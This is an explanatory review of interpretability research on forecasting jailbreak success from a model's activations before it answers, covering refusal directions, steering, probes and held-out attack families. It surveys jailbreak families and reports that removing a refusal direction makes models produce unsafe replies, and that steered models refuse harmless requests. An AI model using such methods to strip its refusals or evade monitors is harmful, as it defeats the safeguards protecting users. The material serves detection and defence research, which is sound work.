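# Predicting Jailbreak Success and Harmful-Request Compliance from Activations Before Generation

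## What is being forecast, and what can be read before the model answers

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, usually by surrounding the request with other text, called the wrapper. The wrapper may be a role-play frame or a string of characters that is meaningless to human readers. The same jailbreak can work on one model and fail on another, and the usual way to find out whether it works is to let the model answer and read the answer.

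A language model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first word of a reply, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record its internal state at that moment. Researchers have tried to forecast from this state whether the model will comply, meaning that its response will give the harmful content requested. A good forecast would let an operator stop an attack before the model produces any harmful text. It would also take little extra computation because, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the model computes this state anyway and no second model has to run.

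Many of the internal signals now proposed for forecasting a model's answer were first developed to detect harmful requests. A signal's success at detecting harmful requests is weak evidence that it can predict how the model will answer them.

### One pass over the prompt

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025), a paper on running models efficiently, divides this processing into two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and it cannot produce any output until that pass is complete. In the second, decode, each further pass produces one more token of the reply. Prefill also stores vectors for every prompt token, and *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes how the later steps reuse them.

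The end of prefill is a natural point to read the activations because nothing random has happened yet. Randomness begins when the software picks output tokens, if the operator has set it to sample among likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. With sampling, a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next, so the best possible forecast for such a prompt is a probability.

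Internally the model is a stack of layers, and each token has its own vector (a list of numbers) that runs up through the whole stack. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this vector as a shared channel: each component takes it as input, computes something and adds the result back in. The name for the channel is the residual stream, and the usual reference for it is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving out some technical detail, a layer does this to the vector h of one token:

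h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from the token itself and from the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the value of h for one token at one layer. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of five open-weight models. Four have between 28 and 36 layers. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is used throughout this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each token in this model therefore has about 131,000 numbers across all layers, and the researcher has to decide which token and layer to use.

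### Two reading positions

Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its activation can't depend on anything later in the prompt. Only tokens near the end can reflect the whole request.

Chat software places the user's instruction inside a chat template, a set of markers that the model saw during training. In Llama 3's template, the instruction is followed by a marker that closes the user's turn and a short header that opens the assistant's. These closing tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference in their activations between prompts must come from the text before them.

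That leaves two obvious places to read activations, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template, after which the reply begins. The model has processed the entire request by both points, yet Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first mainly reflects harmfulness and the second mainly refusal. The template's closing tokens also affect behaviour. When the same group removed them, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9%.

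Papers read activations at different token positions, so two papers can report "the refusal direction" of the same model and mean vectors from different tokens. Kirch and colleagues read the final token of the prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every closing template token and every layer, then kept one. Much later work copies their method. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages over all the closing tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for one model and the fifth from the end for another. *COSMIC* (2025) argues for reading within the template because the vector there holds less of the request's subject matter and more of the model's preparation for its first output token.

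If a jailbreak appends text to a request, the last token of the instruction belongs to the jailbreak wrapper instead of the request. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to attention-based scores, which is that a wrapper changes both the content being judged and the position where it is measured. To address this, they insert a few fixed artificial tokens before the user's text and measure how much the final position attends to them. For activations, reading at the last template token removes part of the difficulty because that token is always the same.

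### From a vector to a score

The simplest way to turn an activation into a score starts with two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Record the activation of each prompt at the chosen token and layer, average within each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the difference-in-means direction. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The score of a new prompt with activation h is its projection, the length of h along r:

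projection = h·r / |r|

Here h·r is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |r| is the length of r.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (3, 4) and |r| = 5. The harmful mean projects to (15 + 24)/5 = 7.8 and the harmless mean to (6 + 8)/5 = 2.8, so the halfway point is 5.3. A new prompt with activation (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/5 = 4.8 and falls on the harmless side, while one with activation (6, 4) scores (18 + 16)/5 = 6.8 and falls on the harmful side.

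Some papers, including *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, use cosine similarity, which also divides the projection by the length of h. This can change how prompts rank. A's activation has length 5 and B's about 7.2, so the cosines are 0.96 for A and 0.94 for B, which reverses their order by projection.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The commonest kind is logistic regression:

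score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the scores fit a set of labels. Kirch and colleagues label each jailbreak prompt by whether it succeeded, so their probe estimates the chance of success. Suppose that such training had produced w = (−1, 1) and b = 2 in the invented example. Prompt A then gets sigmoid(1) = 0.73 and prompt B gets sigmoid(0) = 0.50. The success probe therefore ranks A above B, while the harm projection gives the opposite order. Both rankings can be right because they are based on labels that describe different things.

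The labels therefore matter more than the name of the method. Arditi and colleagues subtract harmless prompts from harmful ones and call the result a refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the same name, but subtracts prompts that the model did not refuse from prompts that it did. The difference is small for plain requests, because the models Arditi and colleagues studied refused nearly all the harmful instructions and usually answered the harmless ones. It matters more for jailbreaks, which can get a model to answer a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues also chose their final direction by how well it switched refusal off and on, rather than by how accurately it predicted refusal.

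### Harm, wrapper and outcome

Luo and colleagues give the distinction a notation:

- H is 1 if the underlying request is harmful and 0 if it is not.
- W is 1 if a jailbreak wrapper surrounds the request and 0 if the request stands alone.
- Y is 1 if the model complied, in the sense of actually producing harmful content, and 0 otherwise.

The first two are fixed before the model runs. Y depends on the model, the sampling settings, and the judge (the person or program that labels the response), so the prompt alone doesn't determine it. Luo and colleagues sent the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts to three models, and one judge labeled 27 of Llama's responses harmful, 70 of Mistral's and 10 of Qwen's. A second judge labeled 14 of the same Llama responses harmful.

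W needs to be a separate variable because harmless requests can also have wrappers. If every harmful prompt in a dataset has a wrapper and no harmless prompt does, a detector that only picks up wrappers would appear to detect harm.

Consider four prompts and a harm score, all invented:

| Prompt | H | W | Y | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Harmless request, wrapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
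| Harmful request, wrapped; the model refuses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Harmful request, wrapped; the model complies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.9 separates harmful prompts from harmless ones without error. But the two harmful prompts have the same score, so it can't be used to tell which attack succeeded. This detector is enough for an operator who wants to block every kind of harmful request, but it doesn't help one who wants to know which attacks will work on the model. Real scores can be worse than tied. Luo and colleagues report one that ranked successful attacks below failed ones.

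### Ranking by pairs

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a score ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with a tie counted as half. For example, if two attacks succeeded, with scores 0.8 and 0.4, and three failed, with scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 (also invented numbers), there are six pairs of one success and one failure. The success at 0.8 scores above all three failures, which adds 3 to the total. The success at 0.4 scores below 0.6, ties with 0.4 and scores above 0.1, which adds 1.5. The AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones.

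The Llama test has 27 successes and 73 failures, which make 1,971 success-failure pairs. Each success appears in 73 of them, so a few unusual prompts can shift the result, and the intervals around such figures are wide.

A forecast of compliance needs to be tested on harmful requests alone, because counting harmless prompts as negatives can raise the AUROC even when the score predicts compliance no better. In the table above, the AUROC for Y among the harmful prompts is 0.5, because their scores are tied. Adding the two harmless prompts as negatives raises it to 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. If the refused prompt had scored 0.95 and the successful one 0.8, the ranking among harmful prompts would be exactly wrong, with an AUROC of 0, but the AUROC over all four rows would still be 0.67.

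### Success rates and balanced data

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that the model complies with, according to the judge. The simplest judge is a search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues use one, but because a response can avoid every such phrase and still contain nothing harmful, they also use a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Kirch and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It counts a response as a success if it fulfils the request, even with a warning, but not if it is vague.

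Most attacks usually fail. Across the attack methods that Kirch and colleagues tried, the median success rate ranged from 2% on the smaller of their two Llama models to 26% on Mistral's model. They trained and tested their probes on balanced data, in which half the prompts succeeded. This is reasonable, since a probe trained on data with 4% successes could score 96% by always predicting failure. But an operator would see a different accuracy, because the prompts an operator receives would not be balanced this way.

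Suppose a hypothetical probe correctly classifies 95% of successful attacks and 65% of failed ones. Its accuracy on balanced data is 80%. If only 40 of 1,000 attacks (4%) would succeed, the probe flags 38 of those 40, but also 336 of the 960 that would fail. Its accuracy falls to 66%, and only about one in ten flagged attacks would have worked. AUROC does not change with the success rate, as long as the mix of attacks within each group stays the same, but it also does not show the number of false alarms.

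### The attack families

Methods of jailbreaking fall into families, and these are the ones that the experiments use most:

- Role-play gives the model a character to whom its rules supposedly do not apply.
- Persuasion rewords the request with techniques that people use on one another.
- Optimised suffixes, of which GCG is the best known, append a machine-found string of tokens to the request.
- AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo search automatically for readable wrappers, the second with a memory of earlier strategies.
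- PAIR and TAP have a second language model revise the prompt over repeated attempts.
- Best-of-N tries many random variations of one prompt.
- Many-shot attacks put a long run of invented dialogues before the real question.
- Encodings such as base64, rot13 and leetspeak disguise the words of the request.
- Prefix and style injection demand a particular opening or format for the answer.

Success rates differ so much between jailbreak methods that the method alone can be a strong clue to the outcome. On the Mistral model in Kirch and colleagues' data, one role-play attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with the median of 26%. A probe could do well there just by learning to recognise that attack, but it would be no use against attacks it was not trained on.

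The remedy is to keep a whole attack family out of the training data and test on it. The difficulty of this test depends on how the experimenter divides attacks into families. If they hold out one role-play character but leave another in the training data, the probe is still trained on attacks similar to those in the test.

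## What the refusal and harmfulness directions encode: comparison and steering experiments

The idea that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who wanted to explain why chat models refuse rather than predict when they will. They studied 13 open-weight models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that stops most refusals when removed and causes refusals when added. Later researchers have compared jailbreak prompts by their position along such directions. Whether that position can predict compliance depends partly on what the direction encodes, which Arditi and colleagues did not settle.

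### A switch for refusal

To turn refusal off, they removed the component along r, the difference-in-means direction, from every token's activation at every layer. To turn it on, they added r to every token's activation at the layer where they had found it:

removal: h′ = h − (h·r / |r|²) r

addition: h′ = h + r

In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (3, 4) and prompt A had the activation (4, 3), with a projection of 4.8. Removing r's direction from this activation gives (1.12, −0.84), which has a projection of 0. Adding r to the original activation gives (7, 7), which has a projection of 9.8, higher than that of the average harmful prompt.

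With the direction removed, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions than the unmodified models did, and wrote unsafe replies. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Removal had little effect on general ability in the largest model of each family, where scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.5 points.

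Removing the refusal direction does not always stop a model from refusing. Without the direction, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of a set of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), but with only 22.6% when it had its default one. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something else must also keep these models from complying. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. That paper chose its layer by how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, which may explain part of the remaining 20%. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by the effect of the intervention, which *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats as a stricter standard than correlation.

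Arditi and colleagues also tested an optimised suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B, appending it to 128 harmful instructions that the model would otherwise refuse. At the last token, the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions. A random suffix of the same length left the similarity high, so adding text alone did not cause the drop. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The result suggests that similarity to the refusal direction might help forecast whether a jailbreak will succeed, but the experiment covered only one suffix on one small model.

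The authors describe "refusal direction" as a functional name and say that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger". Their data cannot show which it represents, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. Telling harm and refusal apart requires harmful prompts that the models answer or harmless prompts that they refuse.

### Sorting the mismatched prompts

Zhao and colleagues collected such prompts for Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Removing the closing template tokens reduced refusals less in Llama 2 (from 100% to 85.3%) and Qwen2 (from 98% to 81.3%) than in Llama 3, whose drop was described earlier. The prompt contains the full request even without these tokens, so they must contribute something to refusal beyond the content of the request.

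To find out what each position holds, the group compared two kinds of mismatched prompt. One was harmful requests that the model answered, many of them from SORRY-Bench, a collection with categories that models often fail to refuse. The other was harmless requests that the model refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. For each layer and position they averaged the activations of two ordinary groups, refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, and then scored every mismatched prompt by which average it resembled more:

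s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A positive score groups the prompt with the refused harmful prompts. Prompt B from the earlier example, with activation (6, 4), fell on the harmful side by projection. With the same two means, its score here is 0.96 − 0.98 = −0.02, which puts it on the harmless side.

The average scores of the mismatched prompts changed sign between the two positions:

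| Mismatched prompts | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Nearer the refused harmful group | Nearer the answered harmless group |
| Harmless but refused | Nearer the answered harmless group | Nearer the refused harmful group |

Activations grouped mainly by harm at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by harm held across the layers in all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. When the researchers repeated the analysis at neighbouring tokens, they found that the instruction's last token was the only position where both kinds of mismatched prompt grouped by harm in every model.

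These scores are averages, so they do not show how reliably one could classify a single prompt. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers also searched for accepted harmful prompts separately at each position, and found them more easily at the first because models refuse less without the closing tokens. The change of sign between positions may therefore partly reflect a difference in the prompts used.

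### Two directions nearly at right angles

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the instruction's last token and a refusal direction from activations at the template's last token. They computed both mainly from harmful prompts that the models refused and harmless prompts that the models answered, so the directions differ mainly in token position. The evidence for calling them "harmfulness" and "refusal" comes from the sorting experiment and the steering experiments that followed.

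On Llama 2 the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. The activations of refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted instructions −0.14. A value of 0.1 is low but not zero; Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives 0.012 as the chance value for two unrelated directions in another 7B model, OLMo-3. He also measured the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and found a similarity of 0.16. When he took both from the instruction's last token, however, their standardised similarity was 0.977, because he had built them from overlapping sets of prompts. The similarity between "harm" and "refusal" therefore depends on the tokens and prompts used to build the directions. It also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026), which reports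 a similar structure in five model families, found the widest divergence in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

The harm and refusal scores can also be correlated across prompts even when the cosine between the two directions is low. On Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a fairly strong positive correlation between the two scores for ordinary prompts. Most harmful prompts scored high on both, and most harmless prompts scored low on both. A researcher who tests only ordinary prompts could therefore use either score and get much the same result.

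The harmfulness direction varies more with the topic of the requests than the refusal direction does. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues computed from requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions from other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. A harm score built from one set of topics may therefore transfer poorly to another.

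### The reply-inversion test

Steering shifts a model's activations along a direction while it runs. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2. These first results did not separate harm from refusal, because a model may refuse an ordinary prompt either because it treats the request as harmful or because steering has pushed it directly towards the words of a refusal.

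Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two explanations predict opposite words. They put the instruction into a sentence about what the user wants, then asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. A stronger judgement of harm should therefore produce "Certainly", and a stronger push towards refusal should produce "No".

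| Instruction and intervention | If the direction encodes harm | If it encodes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, direction added | "No" changes to "Certainly" | "No" remains |
| Harmless, direction subtracted | "No" remains | "No" changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmful, direction subtracted | "Certainly" changes to "No" | "Certainly" remains |

On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions began to change the answers to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful ones changed them to "No". Results for the refusal direction generally matched the last column. The second row is the most informative, because subtracting the refusal direction tended to make the model answer that a harmless request could cause harm, which a direction that encoded harm should not do.

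The test is causal because the prompt stays the same and only the activations change. The sorting experiment instead compared different prompts, which could differ in many ways besides harm and refusal. The group found similar patterns with two other wordings of the question and on Llama 3, but had to adapt the wording to each model because small models sometimes answered the original instruction instead of the question about it.

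The researchers added the two directions to different sets of tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the instruction tokens, which come before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the closing template tokens. This difference in placement may explain part of the contrast, since changes to the final tokens take effect just before the model chooses its first word. Even so, adding the harmfulness direction to the instruction tokens changed the answers, while adding the refusal direction to the same tokens hardly did, which is evidence that the two directions differ.

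In a later replication, Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies on Qwen2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. When he repeated the Llama test with a random direction of equal length as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed none of the replies and pushed them towards "safe". He therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

### What each projection could forecast

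If Zhao and colleagues are right, a projection at the template's last token may closely reflect the model's decision to refuse or comply. By then the model has done nearly all the processing that determines its first word, so a jailbreak that suppresses refusal should already have had its effect. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations also vary less at that position. In four models they varied along the equivalent of roughly 8 to 15 independent dimensions, compared with more than 33 at tokens inside the prompt in the three models for which he gives a figure. A score read at the last token should therefore be less likely to pick up the prompt's topic or phrasing by accident.

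The projection onto the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction measures how harmful the model judges the request to be. It can predict refusal only to the extent that refusal depends on that judgement, and it may be high for both failed and successful attacks. Zhao and colleagues report some successful jailbreaks where it is high.

Harm is also only part of what determines refusal, and its influence seems to vary by model. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements, copied part of the activations from one run into the other, and measured how far the model moved along the refusal direction. On OLMo-3, copying only the component along the harm direction reproduced about a third of the full effect. Copying 16 directions of moral content reproduced about a quarter of the effect on refusal and two-thirds of the effect on the model's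 moral judgement, but with only 42 pairs, this difference was not statistically clear. On Llama 3.1 8B, the harm direction reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal, and the broader set of moral directions reproduced 85%. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one of his tests, so even a perfect harm score would help little in predicting its answers there.

### Several refusal directions

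Later work has also challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including some unrelated to harm, such as refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. The categories had different directions, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The authors attribute this to a shared core of refusal features, with other features affecting the style of the refusal.

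In ordinary models the extra directions provide little protection. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed one difference-in-means direction from each of four models, and attack success rose sharply every time. They also measured activations under six kinds of jailbreak and found that all six weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. But these measurements are averaged over successful and failed attacks, so they show that wrapped prompts differ from plain ones but not whether the drop is related to an attack's success. Many of the attacks failed. Across the five ordinary models they tested, the average success rate of the six attacks ranged from 10.9% on Llama 3 8B to 47.5% on Gemma 2 9B.

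Coalson and Hong then trained models to have several refusal directions. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it together with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. In the resulting version of Llama 3 8B, adding any one of three directions could cut compliance with harmless prompts to below 10%. Removing all ten raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When the researchers left the earlier directions in place during training, removing all ten raised attack success to 97%.

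Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions of the specially trained model by 10 to 58%, depending on the attack and the direction. GCG, the optimised-suffix attack, reduced all five by 10 to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by 53 to 58% and the next three by 25 to 45%. PAIR still succeeded only 1.5% of the time, so someone who monitored only the first direction might have predicted compliance when the model almost always refused. The last five directions had activations near zero on all prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had by then learned to refuse in ways that linear directions do not capture.

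### Why a steering effect is weak evidence of prediction

A direction can control refusal when researchers steer along it and still fail to predict refusal. Researchers choose how far to move the activation, but a forecast has to rely on existing differences between prompts, which may be small or unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 5, where a is the projection onto a refusal direction and b is everything else that affects refusal. Four jailbreak prompts all have a = 3, and their values of b are 1, 1.5, 3 and 4, so the model complies with the first two and refuses the others. Setting a to 0 makes the model comply with all four, and adding 4 to a makes it refuse all four. But a predicts refusal with an AUROC of only 0.5, because it is the same for every prompt.

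Projections in real models aren't identical, but their variation can be small. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction was among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least, yet removing it cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero. A direction with little variation can still predict well if the small differences correlate with the outcome, but only a test against actual responses can show whether they do.

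The best directions for steering and detection may also differ for a mathematical reason. A good detector gives less weight to dimensions in which prompts of the same class differ widely, whereas the difference in means ignores this spread. If the mean difference is again (3, 4), and the variance within each class is 1 in the first dimension and 16 in the second, with no correlation between them, dividing each entry by its variance gives the direction (3, 0.25). The class means are 1.5 standard deviations apart along the original direction and 3.2 apart along the adjusted one.

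Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes. They used three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and compared steering effects at an equal level of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. They did not test refusal, but the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is a mean difference, the kind of direction that was better for steering than for detection in these tests. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that trained probes also pick up predictive information along directions that have little effect on the model's later computation. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect improved steering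 substantially and left detection largely the same.

Steering and detection are still related. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering tends to succeed more often when the positive and negative examples of a behaviour are well separated along the line through their means. For the usual refusal direction, those examples are harmful and harmless prompts, so separating them well does not show that the direction also separates successful attacks from failed ones.

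## Probes trained to predict the response, on known and on new attack families

Refusal and harmfulness directions come mostly from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they relate to compliance only indirectly. A more direct method is to run many jailbreaks on a model, record which ones succeed, and train a probe to predict the outcomes. Kirch and colleagues did this for five open-weight models. Their probes predicted outcomes fairly well for attack methods that were in the training data. When the researchers left one method out of the training data and tested on it, average accuracy on four of the five models was only 41% to 64%.

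### The attempts and their outcomes

Kirch and colleagues took 300 harmful requests from a collection that Jiang and colleagues published in 2024 and applied 35 attack methods to each, producing 10,500 prompts. They also included the 300 original requests, for a total of 10,800. Because every method was applied to the same requests, differences in success rate between methods on one model come from the methods themselves or from chance.

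The best method varied from model to model. The role-play persona that nearly always worked on Ministral 8B ranked in the bottom third of methods on Llama 3.2 3B. Only three methods did better than the plain request on Llama, and the best succeeded 14% of the time. Encoding prompts in base64 or rot13 ranked in the bottom third on all five models.

Llama 3.2 3B complied with only 4.8% of attempts, or roughly 500 prompts. To balance the classes, the researchers set aside most of the failed attempts. Their test sets ranged from 197 prompts for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,138 for Ministral.

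The labels came from the HarmBench judge. As a check, the researchers also ran StrongREJECT, another automated judge, on the same sets of responses. The two judges' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.82. This is reassuring about overall success rates, but a probe trains on labels for individual responses, and two judges can give the same rate while labeling different responses as harmful.

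### Results on familiar attacks

The researchers compared three probes, each of which received the activation of the last prompt token, averaged over all the model's layers. The linear probe was the logistic regression described earlier. The MLP probe put a hidden layer of eight units between the activation and the score, so it could respond to combinations of features that no single direction captures. The transformer probe converted the activation into a sequence of eight vectors and processed them with two small attention layers.

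The table gives accuracies for the linear, MLP and transformer probes, in that order.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Accuracy on known attacks | Mean accuracy on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 77%, 75%, 70% | 47%, 52%, 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 87%, 86%, 88% | 62%, 55%, 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 83%, 81%, 81% | 64%, 55%, 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 89%, 87%, 88% | 79%, 74%, 76% |
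| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 81%, 81%, 79% | 41%, 51%, 48% |

On known attacks, all three designs scored above 80% on both Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. The 95% intervals are about ±2 points for Ministral and up to ±6 for the smaller test sets. Since the classes were balanced, always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The activations before generation therefore contain information that helps predict the outcome, at least for attacks like those in the training data.

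The linear probe matched or beat both of the more flexible probes here on four of the five models. Kirch and colleagues argue from other experiments that jailbreak success depends on non-linear features. In one, they trained each probe on one layer and tested it on the others, and the MLP probes beat the linear ones by an average of 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe caught 137 of 152 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 23 of 138 failed ones. But only about 8% of attempts in the full dataset succeeded, so at the same error rates, about a third of the attempts it flagged there would be real successes. For Gemma, the share would be below a fifth.

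The researchers split these data at random, with every attack method in both the training and test sets. A test prompt could therefore share its wrapper with many training prompts and its underlying request with others. Either overlap could help a probe, since some wrappers work better than others and a model may answer some requests more readily whatever the wrapper.

### One attack method left out

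For the harder test, Kirch and colleagues trained ten probes of each design on the ten most successful attack methods, leaving out a different method each time, and tested each probe on the omitted method. Average accuracy exceeded 70% only on Ministral. On the other models, accuracy on individual methods was often below 50%. Each test had 300 prompts, so the standard error is at most 2.9 percentage points, and sampling noise alone cannot explain results far from 50%.

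All the methods wrap the same 300 requests, so the training data would include many of the test requests in other wrappers. Even so, the probes lost most of their accuracy when the wrapper changed.

Some of the held-out methods were also similar to methods in the training data. The ten most successful methods on Ministral include three role-play attacks and two many-shot attacks that differ in the number of invented dialogues. This similarity may have helped the probes on Ministral, but the same three role-play attacks were among the ten most successful on Llama 3.1 8B, where the probes averaged only 55% to 62%.

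Ministral differs from the other models in several ways that could explain its better results. The paper describes it as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning. It also complied far more often, so the probes had more successes to train on. If most of the ten methods usually work on a model, a probe can also score well on a new method by predicting success for anything that resembles a jailbreak. The paper numbers the held-out methods without naming them, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

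The 50% baseline is also a problem. Each test set has exactly as many prompts as there are requests, which suggests that the researchers tested on every prompt of the held-out method without balancing successes and failures. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. If the test sets were unbalanced, always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time on that model, while the probes averaged 55% to 64%.

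Low accuracy of this kind could mean that the probe's threshold was wrong for the new method. A probe trained on balanced data, where about half the prompts succeed, will raise many false alarms on a method that seldom works. It might still score the few successes above most of the failures. An AUROC for each held-out method would distinguish a badly placed threshold from a useless score, which accuracy can't do.

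### Recognising the attack method

An invented example shows how well a probe can predict attack success by recognising the attack method alone. Suppose two attack families have 100 prompts each, and 90 attacks succeed in family A and 10 in family B. A probe that recognises only the family scores every prompt in A as 1 and every prompt in B as 0.

| Family | Successes | Failures | Probe's score | Correct predictions |
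|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The probe is right on 180 of 200 prompts, an accuracy of 90%. The AUROC compares each of the 100 successes with each of the 100 failures, which gives 10,000 pairs. The 90 successes in A score above the 90 failures in B, so 8,100 pairs are ranked correctly. Another 1,800 pairs are within the same family, so they are ties and count as half, or 900. In the remaining 100 pairs, a success from B scores below a failure from A. The AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. Within each family it is 0.5, because all the prompts in a family have the same score.

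The dataset in this example is already balanced, with 100 successes and 100 failures, so balancing outcomes over the whole dataset doesn't remove the shortcut. A researcher would have to balance them within each family, or measure the AUROC within each family and average the results. A simpler check is to predict each prompt's outcome from its family's success rate alone and see how much the probe improves on that prediction.

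Wrappers are easy to recognise, since a prompt in base64, for example, looks nothing like a role-play. The methods in Kirch and colleagues' data had very different success rates, so recognising the method would have helped a probe on known attacks. The 70% to 89% accuracy figures pool all the methods, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from recognising them.

The same shortcut can push accuracy on a new family below chance. Suppose family C consists of role-plays that resemble those in A, but the model refuses most of them and only 10 of 100 succeed. The probe predicts success for all 100, so its accuracy is 10%. Its AUROC within C is still 0.5, so the low accuracy does not mean that the activations hold a reversed signal that flipping the prediction would exploit.

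The AUROC can fall below 0.5 when a test combines several new families. If a new family D resembles B but succeeds 90 times in 100, the AUROC across C and D together is 0.10, compared with 0.90 across A and B. The ranking within a single family can also reverse if the probe has learned a feature that varies from prompt to prompt. For example, if long role-plays succeeded more often in the training data, the probe may score long prompts higher. It will then rank the attacks in a new family in the wrong order if long prompts fail more often there.

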